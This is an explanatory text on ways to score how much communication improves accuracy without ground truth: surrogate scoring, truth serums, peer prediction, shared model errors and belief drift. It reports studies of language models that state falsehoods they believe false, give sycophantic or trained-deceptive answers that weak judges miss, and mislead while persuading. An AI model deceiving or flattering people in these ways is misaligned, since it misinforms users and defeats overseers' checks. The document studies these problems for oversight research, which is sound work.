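Calculating an accuracy gain requires knowing which state is true, but often nobody knows, or finding out for every conversation would be too expensive. Researchers then use a substitute. From strongest to weakest, the substitutes are a later outcome, labels with a known error rate, the sender's own beliefs, other people's reports and the consistency of the receiver's beliefs. The weaker ones are easier to get but measure something further from accuracy.

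### Waiting for the outcome

If a question will have an answer in a few weeks, an experimenter can record people's beliefs now and calculate the gains later. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket to study how AI models change their minds. The researchers wanted events settled after the models' training data ended, so that no model could remember the answer.

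Single outcomes are noisy, so this method needs many questions. Suppose a forecaster's reports move readers from 0.5 to 0.7 on events that happen 70% of the time. The average gain is 0.12 bits, but each event gives +0.49 bits if it happens and −0.74 if it doesn't. It takes about 90 independent events for the expected average to be two standard errors above zero, and more events if many depend on the same election.

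Waiting for the answer also limits which questions can be scored. We will know by April whether the central bank cut rates in March, but we may never know whether a cut would have prevented the recession. A sender who knows that only short-term forecasts get checked can be careless with everything else.

Some outcomes are also poor evidence of the truth. He et al. had models predict whether an AI conference would accept a paper. Acceptance has a definite answer, but it doesn't settle whether the paper is good. They cite an experiment in which two committees independently judged the same papers, and the committees' decisions had a correlation of only 0.58.

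### Correcting for imperfect labels

Other questions already have an answer, but establishing it is expensive, so researchers may rely on labels from crowd workers or AI models. These labels are sometimes wrong.

Suppose it is raining and the husband on the phone raises his probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.85 bits. A wrong weather label would score the same change as a loss of 2.32 bits. If a labeller records the weather correctly 80% of the time, the average score is therefore 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.21 bits. Wrong labels also make misleading signals look less harmful. If the husband had lowered his probability to 0.1 instead, his loss of 2.32 bits would be scored as 1.69 bits on average.

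Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, show how to undo this if the error rates are known. Let $g_1$ and $g_0$ be the gains if state 1 or state 0 is true, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the chances that the label is wrong in each of those states. When the label names state 1, the corrected gain is

$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,g_1 - e_1\,g_0}{1-e_1-e_0}$$

and when it names state 0, the subscripts swap. In the example, both error rates are 0.2.

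| | Uncorrected gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right (80% of the time) | +0.85 bits | +1.90 bits |
| Label is wrong (20% of the time) | −2.32 bits | −3.38 bits |
| Average | +0.21 bits | +0.85 bits |

The correction exaggerates both scores just enough to make the average correct. It does this separately in each state, so it doesn't require knowing how often it rains. It also works for the Brier score or any other proper score.

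The correction adds noise because it moves the scores further apart. If labels were right only 60% of the time, a right label would give +7.19 bits and a wrong one −8.66, and a small study would be unlikely to detect a gain of 0.85. At 50%, the denominator is zero because the label is no better than a coin toss.

Misjudging the error rate can do as much harm as ignoring it. The corrected average is 0.45 bits if the experimenter thinks these labels are right 90% of the time, and 1.64 bits if the experimenter thinks they are right 70% of the time. The experimenter can tell that 1.64 is wrong, because nobody who starts with a belief of 0.5 can gain more than 1 bit, but would not notice a smaller misjudgement.

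Errors that the label shares with the receiver are worse, because the correction assumes that, in any given state, the label's errors are independent of the receiver's. Suppose the wife gets her weather from an app that is right 80% of the time, the husband assigns probability 0.9 to whatever she says, and the labeller uses the same app. The husband's true average gain is 0.21 bits. Because the label always agrees with the wife, the uncorrected score is 0.85 bits, and the correction raises it to 1.90, even further from the true value.

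One can estimate the error rates by finding the true answers to a random sample of the questions. Liu and Chen also show how to estimate them from agreement alone, by giving each question to three people. Suppose 60% of claims are true and each person is independently right 80% of the time. Then one person says "true" for 56% of claims, two people both say it for 40%, and all three for 31%. These three figures are enough to work out both error rates and the share of true claims, provided one knows whether more than half of the claims are true. Otherwise, one can't tell people who are usually right from people who are usually wrong. In tests on seven sets of human judgements, the method ranked people's reports much as scores based on the real answers did.

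This method also depends on people making errors independently. If all three people copy the same faulty website, the three figures are all 56%, and the equations imply that nobody makes mistakes.

*Replication Markets* (2020) applies the same correction to people's confidence in scientific claims, and describes finding a substitute truth with known error rates as the remaining challenge. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) covers a simpler method that scores each forecaster against the group's average forecast, pushed towards 0 or 1. This method doesn't correct for error rates, so a forecaster who is right when the group is wrong gets a bad score.

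### Inferring what the sender believes

Another option is to use the sender's probabilities in place of the truth, as the expected gain does. Finding out what the sender believes is difficult. One can ask a language model directly, in a setting where it has no reason to mislead, but its answer depends on how the question is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities that two models gave to the same answers under equivalent prompts. Between 4% and 9% of the probabilities changed by at least 0.2.

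A change of that size can determine whether a sender counts as informing or misleading. Suppose a model's statement raises a listener's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. If the model's own probability is 0.9, the expected gain is +0.53 bits, so the model is informing the listener. If the model's probability is 0.7, the expected gain is −0.10 bits, and the same statement counts as misleading.

Wu et al. infer a model's belief by comparing its answers to a complex question and a simpler one about the same fact. They borrow an idea from psychology, that people are more likely to reveal what they really think when a question takes little effort. Each puzzle lists who can contact whom in a group of invented people, and asks whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. In the key puzzles one link is missing, so the answer is no. A follow-up question in the same conversation asks about a shorter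 part of the chain that includes the missing link. If a model wrongly answers yes to the first question and correctly answers no to the second, Wu et al. count this as a sign that it stated something it believed to be false.

But the model may have lost track of a long chain and guessed. Wu et al. therefore also compare its accuracy on complete chains and on broken ones of the same length. Random guessing wouldn't favour either kind, so they take a consistent leaning as a sign of a hidden aim. Of the four models they examined most closely, o3-mini leaned towards denying connections that existed, and the other three towards asserting connections that didn't.

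A model can lean toward one answer without a hidden aim, though. A model that is good at following links but bad at noticing gaps would say yes too often on long chains and still spot the gap in short ones, which would raise both scores. Wu et al. also score the answers against each puzzle's known solution. Without a solution, one could still see that two answers conflict, but would have to assume that the answer to the simpler question revealed the model's belief.

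Even a perfect reading of the sender's beliefs would measure honesty rather than accuracy. A model that sincerely passes on a common medical myth scores well, however many people it misinforms. The sender's beliefs are a good substitute for the truth only when the sender is known to be well informed, as when a seller describes their own house.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) scores people's answers using only what other people say. Everyone answers a question and predicts how common each answer will be. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

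Let $x_k$ be the share of people who give answer $k$, and $y_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Someone who gives answer $k$ and predicts shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ receives

$$\log_2\frac{x_k}{y_k} + \sum_j x_j \log_2\frac{p_j}{x_j}$$

The first term rewards surprisingly common answers. The second penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero if they are exactly right.

Suppose we ask a group whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, and most people get it wrong.

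| | People who say Canberra | People who say Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 40% | 60% |
| Share they expect to say Canberra | 30% | 20% |
| Score for the answer | +0.77 bits | −0.34 bits |
| Score for the prediction | −0.03 bits | −0.15 bits |
| Total | +0.73 bits | −0.49 bits |

The geometric mean of the predictions for Canberra is 23.5%, well below the actual 40%, so the minority's correct answer gets the higher score. People who know the capital often know that others get it wrong, while people who think it is Sydney have less reason to expect disagreement. Prelec proved that in a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, each person gets the highest expected score by answering honestly if everyone else does.

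The scores add up to zero over the group, so they can rank answers but can't show whether a message made the whole group better informed. A false answer can also score well if it is more common than people expect. If 20% of people privately believe a conspiracy theory and everyone expects 10% to say so, the theory scores +1 bit.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the truth serum to train language models not to change their answers to please a user. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses from the same model and treated them as answers from 64 different people. Each response had to include an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". An answer given only to agree with the user should be less surprisingly common than an honest one, so it should score lower on average.

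Before training, a model with three billion parameters changed 23% of its answers when the user stated an opinion. Afterwards it changed 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But the test had only 100 questions, and three of the four other models showed no clear improvement on it. Training on the predictions alone worked nearly as well as training on the full score. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, since that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. Training on the answers alone made the model give the same answer to every question.

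The reward is based on what the model believes, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes consistently. The reward would also be just as high if the model always said the opposite of what it believed. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model being mostly truthful when training begins.

### Predicting one answer from another

A related method, called peer prediction, scores an answer by how well it helps someone predict other people's answers. In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, the predictor is a small language model, which they call the expert. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ is another model's answer to the same question, the score is

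$$\log_2 \frac{\Pr(A_t \mid A_s)}{\Pr(A_t)}$$

using the expert's probabilities. This is an accuracy gain, with the expert as the receiver and the other model's answer in place of the truth. Suppose the other model answers "yes", which the expert thought had a probability of 0.5. If the answer being scored raises that probability to 0.8, it earns 0.68 bits. If it lowers it to 0.2, it loses 1.32 bits.

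Qiu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on direct ratings of each answer by a seven-billion-parameter judge worked less well. In tests of how well scores distinguished honest from deceptive answers, judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction did well even when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

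Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can predict a witness's answer without help, so an informant makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the informant, who can help a lot by being honest or do a lot of harm by being deceptive.

The method works much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average peer-prediction scores and average accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A correct answer to a general-knowledge question may do little to help predict other models' answers if those models share a popular misconception.

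Whether honest answers score higher also depends on the other models. In one experiment with four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The theory guarantees that honest answers score higher if the other participants are honest, which is little help if they were all trained to make the same false claim.

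### When models agree on a mistake

Models don't have to collude to agree on something false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same claims in pairs. If the two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

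Two models that each accept 20% of false claims would both accept 4% of them if their errors were independent. The share rises to 9.8% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average Gorbett and colleagues found for models from the same family when they read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the share only to 8.2%. Choosing models that each accept 10% of false claims would reduce it to 4.2%, even with a correlation of 0.36.

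The measured benefit of mixing families was even smaller. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs, and same-family pairs did slightly better when the models' internal activity was read a different way. In the written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models called true were false.

Asking one model several times doesn't solve the problem either. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* audited nine errors from one model and eight from another. In four of the nine and two of the eight, three further responses from the same model all supported the original wrong answer.

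Agreed error matters most when one language model labels the claims of another. If a seller model repeats a myth to a buyer and the labelling model makes the same error, the myth will be labelled true. Correcting for the labeller's average error rate can then inflate the score, as it did with the weather app.

Contradictions can expose some of these errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true claim in six of those 10. The check shows that they share errors on at least 6% of the false claims, but the real figure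 is 10%. The check is least useful for models trained to answer such pairs consistently, because they can be wrong without contradicting themselves.

### Changes of mind that someone could have predicted

A receiver's beliefs can also be inconsistent over time. A rational receiver's expected change of belief is zero, because the posterior for each possible signal, weighted by how likely the signal is, averages out to the prior:

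$$\sum_m \Pr(m)\Pr(\text{state} \mid m) = \Pr(\text{state})$$

If the husband thinks his wife is equally likely to move his belief to 0.9 or to 0.1, his belief beforehand should be 0.5. If he expects to end up at 0.7 on average, he should already be at 0.7. So if an observer can use something people already knew to predict which way their beliefs will move, something is wrong with how they form those beliefs, and the observer can detect this without knowing the truth.

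He and colleagues use this to test how language models reason. Another model, GPT-4o, reads each step of the reasoning and estimates the probability it expresses. Let $b$ be the probability before a step and $\Delta b$ the change. They fit the line

$$\Delta b = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b + \text{error}$$

and call the slope $\beta_1$ the Martingale Score, after the mathematical term for a quantity with no expected change. A positive slope means that models tend to become more confident of whatever they already favoured. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 moves up by 0.05 more per step, on average, than one that starts at 0.3.

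They tested six models on forecasts, paper acceptances and debates from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, where people post opinions and invite others to change them. When models reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for paper acceptances and 0.10 for the Reddit debates. Telling models to think critically made little difference overall. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, there was no significant drift in either direction.

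In forecasting, setups with more drift were also less accurate, which suggests that the score can serve as a warning when the answers are unknown. However, drift doesn't show whether the reasoning made beliefs better or worse. Suppose a model's first forecasts are too cautious, giving 0.6 for events that happen 80% of the time and 0.4 for events that happen 20% of the time. After more reasoning, it moves to 0.8 and 0.2. The slope is 2, a very large drift, but it arises because the first forecasts were too cautious, and the reasoning improved accuracy by 0.13 bits on average.

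The absence of drift is even less informative. The husband who has his wife's code words backwards is equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.1, so his belief doesn't drift, yet he loses 2.32 bits every time. The beliefs of someone who never changes their mind don't drift either.

One can also look for drift that depends on the sender. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, people who heard the case for a conspiracy theory and people who heard the case against it ended up about 26 points apart in their beliefs, on average. The researchers chose the AI's side at random, so the side it took was no evidence about the theory. Rational listeners who knew this would have ended up with the same average belief in both groups. The gap therefore shows, without anyone checking whether the theories were true, that people gave the arguments too much weight. Their reasoning may still have been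 sound, since nobody had told them that the AI's side was random. The gap also doesn't show which group ended up closer to the truth.

### Questions without a true answer

Some questions have no true state, such as whether a country ought to raise its retirement age. A shift in opinion on such a question has no accuracy gain to measure, but the claims that caused it can still be true or false.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far people's opinions moved, and separately checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Where these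 methods increased persuasiveness, they tended to reduce accuracy. The most persuasive models worked by filling their arguments with information, more of which was wrong.

This is good evidence about what the models said, but it doesn't measure what people ended up believing. A false claim that nobody notices does little harm, and a persuader can mislead with accurate claims, as the model in the conspiracy experiments did when told to use only those. Researchers could measure beliefs by asking people about facts that bear on the policy. For example, they could ask people before and after a conversation about the retirement age how likely pension spending is to exceed a certain amount under current law. They could then report the shift in opinion alongside the gain or loss of accuracy about pensions.

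### Penalties based on words alone

An enforcer who wants to penalise deception may have only the sender's words as evidence. Bertomeu and Cheynel consider this case in an appendix to their model of a sender who wants to appear to be in good condition. In the main model, the deception penalty depends on the gap between the receiver's belief and the sender's. In the appendix, the enforcer never learns the state or what the sender knew about it. The enforcer sees only the report and what the literally correct report would have been, works out what these imply about the state, and penalises the sender if the receiver believes something else.

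This penalty doesn't improve communication. Two companies' correctly prepared accounts can show the same loss even though one is really losing money and the other is healthy. The healthy company shows a loss only because of an accounting rule. Under the penalty, both have the same incentives, so they send the same report, and neither the enforcer nor investors can tell them apart.

In the earlier example, raising the deception penalty from 0 to 10 increased the receiver's average gain from 0.50 to 3.34 bits. If that penalty is based on words alone, the gain stays at 0.50 bits however high the penalty is, and only the separate penalty for literal falsehood still restrains the sender.

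Bertomeu and Cheynel present this as an extreme case, and prove it for equilibria in which reports and beliefs are linear. Their main model applies if an enforcer can eventually see imperfect but informative evidence of the real state. An AI developer who relies on transcripts alone to penalise a model for misleading people may be close to the extreme case. Checking the facts behind a random sample of the conversations would give the developer some evidence of the truth on which to base the penalty.
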